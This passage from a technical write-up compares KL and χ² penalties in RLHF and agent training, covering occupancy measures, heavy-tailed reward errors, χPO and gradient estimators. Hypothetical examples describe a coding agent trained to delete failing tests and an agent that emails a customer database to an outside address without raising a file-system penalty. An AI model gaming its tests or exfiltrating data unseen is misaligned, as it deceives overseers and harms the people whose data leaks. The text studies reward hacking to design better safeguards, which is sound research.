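$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

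The right side is the action-distribution penalty without its factor $1-\gamma$, so it is a sum over steps and not an average.

This follows from the occupancy of a text of $t$ tokens together with its next token, which is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ times the product of all $t+1$ token probabilities. The factor $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ is the same for both policies, so it cancels from the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum with one term per token. The token at position $i$ contributes to every text that extends at least that far, and those texts have a total weight of $(1-\gamma)(\gamma^i+\gamma^{i+1}+\dots)=\gamma^i$. The undiscounted version of this result is the token-by-token form of the KL penalty from the opening section.

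A two-token example shows that this works for KL but not for χ². The reference model writes two tokens, each A or B with probability 0.5. The trained model also writes two tokens, each A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2.

| Response | Reference | Trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

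The KL divergence is 0.1927 nats for each token, which adds up to 0.385. Computed from the table, it is

$$0.64\ln 2.56+0.32\ln 0.64+0.04\ln 0.16\approx 0.385,$$

the same number. The χ² divergence is $0.8\times 1.6+0.2\times 0.4-1=0.36$ for each token, which adds up to 0.72. From the table it is

$$0.64\times 2.56+0.32\times 0.64+0.04\times 0.16-1\approx 0.85.$$

Probability ratios multiply along a text, and χ² has no logarithm to turn the product into a sum. When the token probabilities do not depend on the earlier tokens, as here, the quantity $1+\chi^2$ multiplies too: $1.36^2\approx 1.85$. The general rule is

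$$\chi^2(\text{whole response})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t w_t\,\chi^2_t,$$

where $\chi^2_t$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at step $t$, and $w_t$ is the probability ratio of the text written before that step. In the example, the first token counts 0.36, and the second counts $1.36\times 0.36\approx 0.49$. The same formula for KL has a weight of one everywhere.

The difference becomes large over a long text. If a model shifts 500 independent tokens from 50/50 to 55/45, its KL divergence is 2.5 nats. The token-level χ² values add up to 5, but the χ² divergence between the whole responses is $1.01^{500}-1\approx 144$. Adding up χ² token by token therefore does not give the penalty from Theorem 5.1.

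### Random users and tools

Lemma A.7 assumes that the environment is deterministic. This is true when a model appends tokens to its own text, but a user can answer a question in many ways, and a web search can return different results on different days. Some work on agents keeps the assumption anyway. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats mathematics with external tools as a deterministic case, which is easier to analyse than the general one. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes the same of code execution.

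The equality for KL does not need this assumption, provided that the state records everything the environment returned. Write $o_k$ for the observation after action $a_k$, such as a user's reply or the output of a command. The probability of a whole history $h$ that starts from prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Pr}_\pi(h)=\rho(x)\prod_k \pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,P(o_k\mid h_k,a_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the history before step $k$ and $P$ is the environment's probability of each observation. The reference policy faces the same prompts and the same environment, so $\rho$ and every $P$ cancel:

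$$\frac{\mathrm{Pr}_\pi(h)}{\mathrm{Pr}_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)}=\prod_k\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k\mid h_k)}.$$

For example, suppose the reference model asks the user a clarifying question in 20% of conversations and the trained model in 60%, and 70% of users who are asked give a useful reply. The share of conversations with both a question and a useful reply rises from 14% to 42%. The ratio is 3, which equals $0.6/0.2$, so the developer can compute it without knowing the 70% figure.

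Taking the logarithm and averaging gives the same equality for KL, now with a random environment. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello et al., 2024) proves that the KL divergence between two policies' distributions of whole conversations is the expected sum of the divergences at each turn. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the same decomposition for reinforcement learning in general. The DMPO training method, from *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan et al., 2024), relies on the cancellation to avoid modelling the environment.

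The cancellation fails if the two policies face different environments. For example, if a developer collected the reference model's conversations from real users and the trained model's from simulated users, the estimated occupancy ratio would reflect differences between the users as well as between the models.

Language agents usually use history states. Yu and colleagues' coding agent acts on the full record of its commands and their outputs. For conversations, Yuan and colleagues add the user's next message to the state after each turn. With these states, an occupancy KL penalty is the same as a summed KL penalty, however many turns the agent takes.

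### Merging histories into summary states

The two penalties differ when several histories lead to the same state. A coding agent's state could be the contents of its file system, regardless of which commands produced them. Lang and colleagues describe a tool-using agent whose state is the user's request plus a summary of the results so far. Outside language models, histories normally share states. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that even in deterministic environments, very rarely does each state have only one sequence of actions leading to it.

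The occupancy ratio of a summary state $z$ is an average over the histories that lead to it:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Pr}_\pi(z)}{\mathrm{Pr}_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}=\sum_{h\to z}\frac{\mathrm{Pr}_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)}{\mathrm{Pr}_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Pr}_\pi(h)}{\mathrm{Pr}_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)}.$$

Merging histories can lower an f-divergence but cannot raise it, because a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. This is the data-processing inequality.

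In the two-token example, suppose the state records only whether the two letters match. The probability of a match is 0.68 for the trained model and 0.5 for the reference. The KL divergence falls from 0.385 to 0.066, and χ² falls from 0.85 to 0.13. If the state records the number of As instead, only AB and BA merge. Both divergences stay the same because AB and BA have the same ratio of trained to reference probability.

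Merging also makes the ratio harder to compute. The weights in the average contain the environment's probabilities, which no longer cancel, so the developer cannot compute the ratio from the two models' token probabilities alone and has to estimate it from samples.

In the opening example, a history includes the step at which the agent slipped. Under the new policy, the agent is still safe, and so still has a choice, at an average of 63.4 of the 100 steps. The summed action KL is therefore $63.4\times 0.01407\approx 0.89$ nats. The final state shows whether the agent slipped but not when, and its KL divergence is 0.87 nats. The 0.02 difference comes from the timing, since the agents that slip do so somewhat earlier under the new policy.

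So the summed KL penalty does register the change in outcomes. The data-processing inequality makes it an upper limit on the KL divergence of any summary of what the agent did. For instance, suppose training raises the share of runs in which a coding agent deletes failing tests from 0.1% to 30%. The KL divergence of that one outcome is

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.001}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.999}\approx 1.46,$$

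so the summed action KL must be at least 1.46 nats, however the agent spreads the change over its steps. In runs of 2,000 tokens, however, this could be as little as 0.0007 nats per token, which is easy to overlook on a chart of average KL.

### What averaging hides

Theorem A.5 appears to contradict this, since it covers the KL divergence too. The explanation is the factor $1-\gamma$ in its objective, which divides the sum by the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. For any choice of state on which both policies act, the following holds:

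$$\text{averaged action KL}\;\le\;\text{occupancy KL}\;\le\;\text{summed action KL}.$$

The right-hand inequality follows from the equality for histories and the effect of merging. The left-hand one holds because the KL divergence over state-action pairs is the divergence over states plus the averaged action KL. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) analyses the KL over pairs and its action part as two separate regularizers. With the KL over pairs, the optimal solution reweights the reference's distribution over state-action pairs, while with the action part it reweights the reference's action probabilities within each state.

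The table shows the three quantities for the maintenance example from the opening section, where $\gamma=0.9$, and for the four-state environment.

| | Averaged action KL | Occupancy KL | Summed action KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that stays broken | 0.076 | 0.611 | 0.76 |
| Machine that repairs itself | 0.133 | 0.245 | 1.33 |
| Four states, $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.00026 | 0.0115 | 0.0261 |
| Four states, $\gamma=0.999$ | 0.000026 | 0.0113 | 0.0258 |

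In the last two rows, making the horizon ten times longer makes the average ten times smaller but hardly changes the sum. The proof of Theorem A.5 depends on this decrease in the average.

A summed KL penalty can even give a guarantee like that of Theorem 5.1 if the rewards are bounded. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how far an average can move between two distributions: if a quantity's largest and smallest values differ by $c$, its average changes by at most $c\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Apply this to the error $e=\tilde Z-rZ$ from the proof of Theorem 5.1. With $K$ for the summed action KL, the true gain $G$ and the proxy gain $g$ satisfy

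$$G\ge\frac{g-c\sqrt{K/2}}{r}.$$

In the four-state environment, $e$ ranges from −1.6 to 1.6, so $c=3.2$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the penalty is $3.2\times\sqrt{0.0261/2}\approx 0.37$, which exceeds the proxy gain of 0.066, so the harmful policy scores lower than the reference. This is compatible with Theorem A.5 because the penalty, written in terms of the averaged KL, contains $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a designer could not fix it as a function of that KL before knowing the horizon.

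Related bounds appear in work on imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) measures the distance between policies by the same sum, which it calls the trajectory KL. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) bounds the difference in total return by the product of $\sqrt{2}$, the maximum reward, the effective horizon and the square root of the occupancy KL. In *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the bound based on the averaged action KL grows quadratically with the effective horizon, while the bound based on an occupancy divergence grows linearly.

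Research on language models generally uses the sum. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) includes the KL divergence at each step in the return, and *Advantage Matching* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, adds up the log-ratios along the trajectory. GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO, averages its loss over the tokens of a response. In the formula that Yuan and colleagues give, this average includes both the reward term and the KL term, so for responses of the same length, the balance between them is the same as with a sum.

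That balance also depends on how often the agent earns reward. In RLHF, the reward model scores each response once, so the score does not automatically grow with length. If the agent in the four-state environment received its average reward as one score at the end, the harmful policy would gain 0.066 in proxy reward at a summed KL of 0.026. A coefficient above about 2.6 would make that policy score below the reference at either horizon. If the agent instead collected reward at every step, the total proxy gain would be about 6.6 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 67 at $\gamma=0.999$ with the same summed KL, and the problem behind Theorem A.5 would return. An agent that earns a single reward for passing a test suite is therefore less exposed to this problem than one that earns points throughout a long task.

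One weakness that remains even with a single score is that the standard penalty is proportional to the KL divergence rather than its square root. For small changes in behaviour, halving the change halves the proxy gain but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. In the four-state environment, the proxy gain from a small enough harmful shift therefore always exceeds the penalty.

The guarantee also fails when rewards have no upper or lower limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, meaning errors whose probability falls only slowly as their size grows. Suppose that in one response out of 100, a policy writes something that the reference would write once in 500 million responses. The KL divergence is only about 0.14 nats, but a large enough reward error on those texts can dominate the average reward.

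### What a summary state adds, and what it must keep

Laidlaw and colleagues expect that the two kinds of penalty "will likely diverge in the near future", once developers train language agents over several turns or with tools. This is correct for agents whose designers choose a summary state. For KL with history states, however, a lemma by Lang and colleagues implies the opposite, in a paper that Laidlaw and colleagues cite for such training. Neither the number of turns nor the randomness of users and tools makes the penalties differ.

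It is also partly correct for χ². Even when each state is the full history, the χ² divergence between whole histories differs from the sum of the per-step divergences. The developer can still compute its ratios from the two models' own probabilities, but a product of many ratios varies widely from sample to sample.

If both penalties use KL and the same coefficient, a penalty on a summary state is never stricter than the summed KL penalty. Its advantage is that it can ignore harmless changes. An action penalty can't do this even when summed over steps, because the sum, like the average, is higher for the machine that repairs itself than for the one that stays broken. Similarly, if training leads a coding agent to search for a function by name where the reference model would browse folders, nearly every command changes and the KL penalty rises. A penalty on the final contents of the file system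 would be zero if the agent leaves the same files.

This may explain why none of 21 coefficients for an action penalty produced a policy better than the reference in the glucose simulation. Averaging alone cannot account for the failure, because with a fixed horizon the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the choice of coefficient absorbs. A more likely cause is that an action penalty penalizes all changes in dosing alike, so a coefficient strong enough to prevent the dangerous drift would also prevent useful adjustments.

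A summary state can also leave out too much. Theorem 5.1 applies to it only if neither reward depends on anything the summary omits. Suppose two coding runs leave identical files, but in one the agent first emailed the customer database to an outside address. A penalty on the file system cannot distinguish the runs, so the agent could email the database in every run without increasing the penalty. The designer would have to add outgoing messages to the state, and think of anything else the true reward might depend on. History states omit nothing, but with KL they give the ordinary penalty again.

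## Choosing the divergence: χ² or KL for single responses

For a chatbot's single response, an occupancy penalty and an action penalty are the same, so the designer only has to choose the divergence. The choice matters most for responses that training makes much more likely. Write $d$ for the logarithm of the probability ratio:

$$d=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_\pi[d],\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{d}-1].$$

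A response with $d=5$ has become 148 times as likely. It contributes 5 to the KL average and 147 to the χ² average. At $d=10$ the contributions are 10 and about 22,000. When all the ratios stay close to one, the χ² divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so χ² with half the coefficient gives nearly the same penalty as KL.

A response that has become rarer has a negative $d$, which seems to reduce the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues correct this by adding $e^{-d}$ inside both averages, which changes each total only by a constant because $e^{-d}$ averages to one under the new policy. In this form, the penalty on a response is lowest at $d=0$, and KL and χ² penalize a response that has become much rarer about equally.

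### A one-in-a-million response

Suppose the reference model gives some response with probability one in a million, and training raises this to 1% while scaling down all other responses equally. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.082,\qquad \chi^2=\frac{0.01^2}{10^{-6}}+\frac{0.99^2}{0.999999}-1\approx 100.$$

If the reward model scores this response $\Delta$ points above the average of the others, the change adds about $0.01\Delta$ to the average reward. With a coefficient of $\beta$, the KL penalty is $0.082\beta$, so the change improves the regularized objective only if $\Delta$ exceeds $8.2\beta$. Under a χ² penalty with the same coefficient, $\Delta$ has to exceed $10{,}000\beta$. For the square-root form in Theorem 5.1, with coefficient $\lambda$, the threshold is $1{,}000\lambda$. At a coefficient of 0.1, the thresholds are 0.8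 points for KL, 100 for the square-root form and 1,000 for χ².

Under KL, raising the response's probability further adds little to the penalty. Always giving the response has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, so a reward lead of about $14\beta$ is enough to justify it.

### The optimal policy under each penalty

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same number $\nu$ for every response that the policy gives. For a KL penalty this means

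$$r-\beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-\beta=\nu\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For a χ² penalty it means

$$r-2\beta\,\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=\nu\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{r-\nu}{2\beta}\Big),$$

with $\nu$ again chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below $\nu$ get probability zero. If none do, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is simply $1+(r-\bar r)/2\beta$, where $\bar r$ is the reference model's average score.

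The table applies both formulas with $\beta=1$ to a prompt with four possible responses. The reward model's scores are right for the first three and badly wrong for the fourth, D.

| Response | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference | KL-optimal | χ²-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.0% | 32.3% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 30% | 3.3% | 34.4% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 19.9% | 5.9% | 32.8% |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
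| **Average true reward** | | | **0.70** | **0.15** | **1.00** |

A larger coefficient would improve the KL policy's true reward, but only to a maximum of 0.94, at $\beta$ around 2.1. The χ² policy reaches 1.91 at its best coefficient, about 0.10, because it can move most of the probability to C while keeping D at 4%.

With the square root in Theorem 5.1, the optimal policy keeps its cut-off linear shape but moves a different distance from the reference policy. At the always-safe setting $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}$, exact training has no incentive to move away from the reference, because the proxy gain never exceeds the penalty $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For smaller $\lambda$, doubling a small shift that improves the regularized objective doubles both the gain and the penalty, so the optimal policy moves at least until some responses reach probability zero.

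*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how to sample from the χ²-optimal policy without training a model. The method draws many responses from the reference model, estimates the cutoff from their scores, and accepts a response with probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds the cutoff. The baseline, best-of-N, returns the highest-scoring of $N$ responses.

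They tested best-of-N and the χ² method on school mathematics problems, using the model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per problem. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%, about its margin of error. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the χ² method 12.4%. The χ² figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best coefficient. Still, the χ² method did better than best-of-N with the poor reward model and only slightly worse with the good one. The experiment did not include a KL-optimal policy, which is much harder to sample this way because the number of draws grows exponentially, rather than proportionally, with the reward range divided by $\beta$.

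### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if $\Pr(X>t)$ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}\Pr(X>t)$ grows without limit for every $a>0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

The central proof constructs a policy that exploits a heavy tail. Choose a high threshold $t$. Raise the total probability of all responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, and leave the relative probabilities unchanged on either side of the threshold. These responses score more than $t$, so they add roughly $c$ or more to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is at most about

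$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(X>t)},$$

where $X$ is the proxy score under the reference. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. Since $c$ can be any number, the proxy gain can be as large as one likes. If the true reward is light-tailed, a vanishing KL divergence leaves no room for it to rise. The policy then has a huge proxy reward, a negligible penalty and no true gain.

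The argument requires a deterministic environment and a reward that depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF. It does not require the error to be independent of the true reward. The weakness remains if the designer applies KL to occupancy measures instead of action distributions.

A χ² penalty blocks this construction for some heavy tails. The table works through two power laws with $c=1$.

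| $\Pr(X>t)$ under the reference | Threshold $t$ | Proxy gain | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| $1/t^3$ | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |
| $1/t^{1.5}$ | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.0025 | 0.030 |
| $1/t^{1.5}$ | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 0.000006 | 0.0010 |

With the first power law, χ² grows with the threshold, and the penalty becomes large enough to rule out the policy. With the second, χ² shrinks along with KL. The results differ because only the first distribution has finite variance. Theorem 5.1 has the same limit, since it applies only when the error's standard deviation under the reference is finite.

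The optimal policies show the same difference between KL and χ². The constant $Z$ in the KL formula is the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is infinite for every heavy-tailed reward, so no KL-optimal policy exists for these rewards. The χ²-optimal policy's average proxy reward depends on the reference policy's average of $r^2$, which is finite whenever the reward's variance is finite.

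#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded. They may still look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, and this matters more in practice than the bound.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were roughly normally distributed, and Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat were too. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

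Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the team also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so exploiting it would not be worthwhile under a KL penalty. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

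Light tails do not guarantee safety either. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But in real training, Stiennon and colleagues found that too much optimization makes summaries worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, even though the errors at each level of quality are light-tailed and average zero.

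### χ² in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It inverts the KL-optimal formula, which gives $r=\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Putting this into the reward-model loss from the opening section cancels the constant and leaves a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

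In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues change the function applied to each probability ratio $z$. Their method, χPO, replaces $\ln z$ with

$$\phi(z)=z+\ln z,$$

and clips the difference between the two terms to a fixed range. The term $z$ comes from a χ² penalty and the term $\ln z$ from a KL penalty. A pure χ² penalty would not work here because all responses below the cutoff get probability zero, whatever their reward, so the formula has no inverse. The KL term keeps every probability positive. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) has since characterized all the functions for which this kind of training remains tractable.

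If one response's reward is $20\beta$ higher than that of a response whose probability has not changed, the difference is one point at $\beta=0.05$, a common value for DPO. To fit this difference, DPO has to make the better response 485 million times as likely as before, while χPO has to make it only 18 times as likely, since $\phi(1)=1$ and $\phi(18.1)=18.1+\ln 18.1\approx 21$.

#### The coverage guarantee

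Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference model's data cover a policy by that policy's average probability ratio, which equals $1+\chi^2$. They prove that with $n$ preference pairs and a well-chosen $\beta$, χPO's true reward falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$K\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{n}},$$

with high probability. The factor $K$ depends on the reward range and the size of the model class. The bound says that χPO can compete with any policy whose responses are reasonably common in the data. Guarantees for DPO instead depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. In one constructed example, χPO's shortfall falls like $1/\sqrt n$ and DPO's only like $1/\log n$, whatever its $\beta$. Ignoring constants, a shortfall of 0.01 takes 10,000 pairs in the first case and $e^{100}$ in the second.

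The proof assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the data and that the model class contains the optimal policy. $K$ grows exponentially with the reward range, so the bound is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting results. The best $\beta$ also depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, which a developer does not know. A default choice of $\beta$ still gives a guarantee, but with $1+\chi^2$ outside the square root.

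#### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, with $\beta=0.05$ and one epoch, the two methods differ by less than the standard errors. χPO's advantage appears at bad settings. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where χPO is always more strongly regularized because it adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. With each method at its best setting, the experiment shows no clear difference.

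*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) tested χPO on preference data that a mix of other models had written, which is common in practice but breaks the assumption behind χPO's guarantee. With each method at its best epoch, χPO still beat the initial model in 70.7% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B and 82.8% with Mistral-7B. DPO with an added supervised loss won 69.7% and 72.4%, and the paper's own method won 76.1% and 87.2%. That method trains several models on separate parts of the data, estimates uncertainty from their disagreement, and favours responses to which they all assign high probability.

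### The case for KL

KL is easy to estimate from the two models' token log-probabilities, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The χ² ratio needs the same log-probabilities, but exponentiating their sum makes the estimate much noisier.

In the earlier example, a model shifts 500 independent tokens from 50/50 to 55/45. The log-ratio has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.2, so about 80 sampled responses are enough to estimate the KL divergence with a standard error of 10%. The probability ratio minus one has a mean of 144 and a standard deviation of about 1,600, so estimating χ² to the same precision takes about 12,600 responses. Most samples give a ratio far below the mean, and a few very large ratios pull the mean up.

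KL also has a Bayesian interpretation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the KL-optimal policy as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Without a penalty, the optimal policy would give only the highest-scoring response. The Bayesian target keeps every response that the reference could give, which helps to preserve fluency and variety. This is a strong argument against training with no penalty but a weaker one against χ², which also spreads probability over many responses. However, because of its cutoff, the χ²-optimal policy may never produce good answers that the reward model gives very low scores.

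The main drawback of χ² is that it also suppresses good responses that the reference rarely gives. In the four-response example, suppose the reward model is right about D, so its true reward is 10. At $\beta=1$, the KL-optimal policy earns an average true reward of 9.0 and the χ²-optimal policy earns 1.1. A designer would have to lower the χ² coefficient to about 0.004 before the policy gave D every time. Both formulas depend only on the score and the reference probability, so a rare response with a high score gets the same probability whether that score is right or wrong.

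The choice should therefore depend on how much the designer trusts high scores for unusual responses. Such scores are more trustworthy when a program checks the answer, as in mathematics, than when a learned model judges it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large training runs, including one with rule-based rewards for reasoning, worked without a KL penalty. It calls KL a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a bad proxy can do without fixing it, and the same is true of χ².

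Developers also tend to favour KL. Lambert observes that developers have used many other regularizers in one generation of models and dropped them in the next, once they could simplify training.

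## Running a χ² penalty in ordinary RLHF: setup, coefficient and results

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the χ² penalty on one language model. Each prompt in that experiment gets a single response, so occupancy and action penalties are identical, and the only comparison is between χ² and KL.

### The setup

The design comes from Coste and colleagues, who had studied the over-optimization of learned reward models. The reference model is their version of Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned on demonstrations from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for instruction-following research. The proxy is Pythia-70M, fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm's preference comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama 3, stands in for the true reward.

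Laidlaw and colleagues trained the policy with PPO at nine coefficients for each penalty, from 0.00008 to 0.8, with five random seeds per coefficient. They then used both reward models to score the policies' responses to held-out prompts.

A large reward model can easily score every response, but it also makes errors. In their four other environments, the team also trained a policy on the true reward to see how much improvement was possible. They skipped this step for the language model because they found that, with enough optimization, a policy could hack the 8-billion-parameter reward model too.

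### The two loss terms

Write $z$ for the probability ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ of a sampled response. The experiment adds one of these terms to PPO's loss:

$$\chi^2:\;\; \lambda\left(z+\frac1z-2\right),\qquad \mathrm{KL}:\;\; \lambda\left(\ln z+\frac1z-1\right).$$

The $1/z$ term is the $e^{-d}$ of the previous section and averages to one under the policy being trained. The first bracket therefore averages to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z]-1$, the χ² divergence, and the second to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln z]$, the KL divergence. The $1/z$ term is there to reduce noise.

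The theorem behind the method penalizes $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, but this loss penalizes χ² itself. The two push the policy in the same direction with different force, since the gradient of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is $\lambda/(2\sqrt{\chi^2})$ times the gradient of χ². A coefficient $\beta$ on plain χ² therefore acts like a square-root coefficient of

$$\lambda=2\beta\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

which grows as the policy moves away from the reference. At a χ² of 0.25 it equals $\beta$, and at a χ² of 100 it is $20\beta$. The theorem's formula for $\lambda$ thus gives no value for $\beta$ until the designer decides how far the policy may move.

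The paper defines the action in these formulas as the sampled response, so $z$ is the ratio for the whole text. PPO implementations usually work token by token, so anyone reproducing the experiment should check that the code computes $z$ over the whole response. In the earlier example of 500 slightly shifted tokens, a token-level penalty with the same coefficient would be nearly 30 times weaker.

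### The same term in the loss and in the reward

A sampled term can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the model's weights changes the average penalty in two ways: it changes the penalty on each response, and it changes how often the model gives each response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, state the general rule. For any function $f$ of the ratio,

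$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(z)]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla f(z)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(z)\,\nabla\ln\pi].$$

If a developer adds $f(z)$ to the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first part of the gradient because it treats the sampled responses as fixed. If the developer instead subtracts $f(z)$ from the reward, the algorithm computes only the second part because it treats the reward as a constant.

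Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B with probability 0.5 each, and the trained model gives A with probability 0.8. The table shows the gradient of each term with respect to A's probability. A term with a positive gradient pushes the model back toward the reference, and a term with a negative gradient pushes it further away.

| Sampled term | Added to the loss | Subtracted from the reward | Correct gradient |
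|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln z$ | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| $\ln z+1/z-1$ | 1.88 | −0.49 | 1.39 |
| $z-1$ | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| $z+1/z-2$ | 3.08 | −0.68 | 2.40 |

To check the 3.08, note that the derivative of $z+1/z-2$ is $(z-1/z)\,\nabla\ln\pi$. The ratio is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and $\nabla\ln\pi$ is $1/0.8=1.25$ for A and $-1/0.2=-5$ for B. The average is

$$0.8\times(1.6-0.625)\times1.25+0.2\times(0.4-2.5)\times(-5)\approx 3.08.$$

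Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the KL rows in general in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. When used as a loss, the plain log-ratio has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. The longer KL term, used in the experiment, gives the gradient of the reversed divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Its restraint comes entirely from the $1/z$, which was only meant to reduce noise.

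The same calculation for the experiment's χ² term gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\nabla\left(z+\tfrac1z-2\right)\right]=\tfrac12\nabla\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

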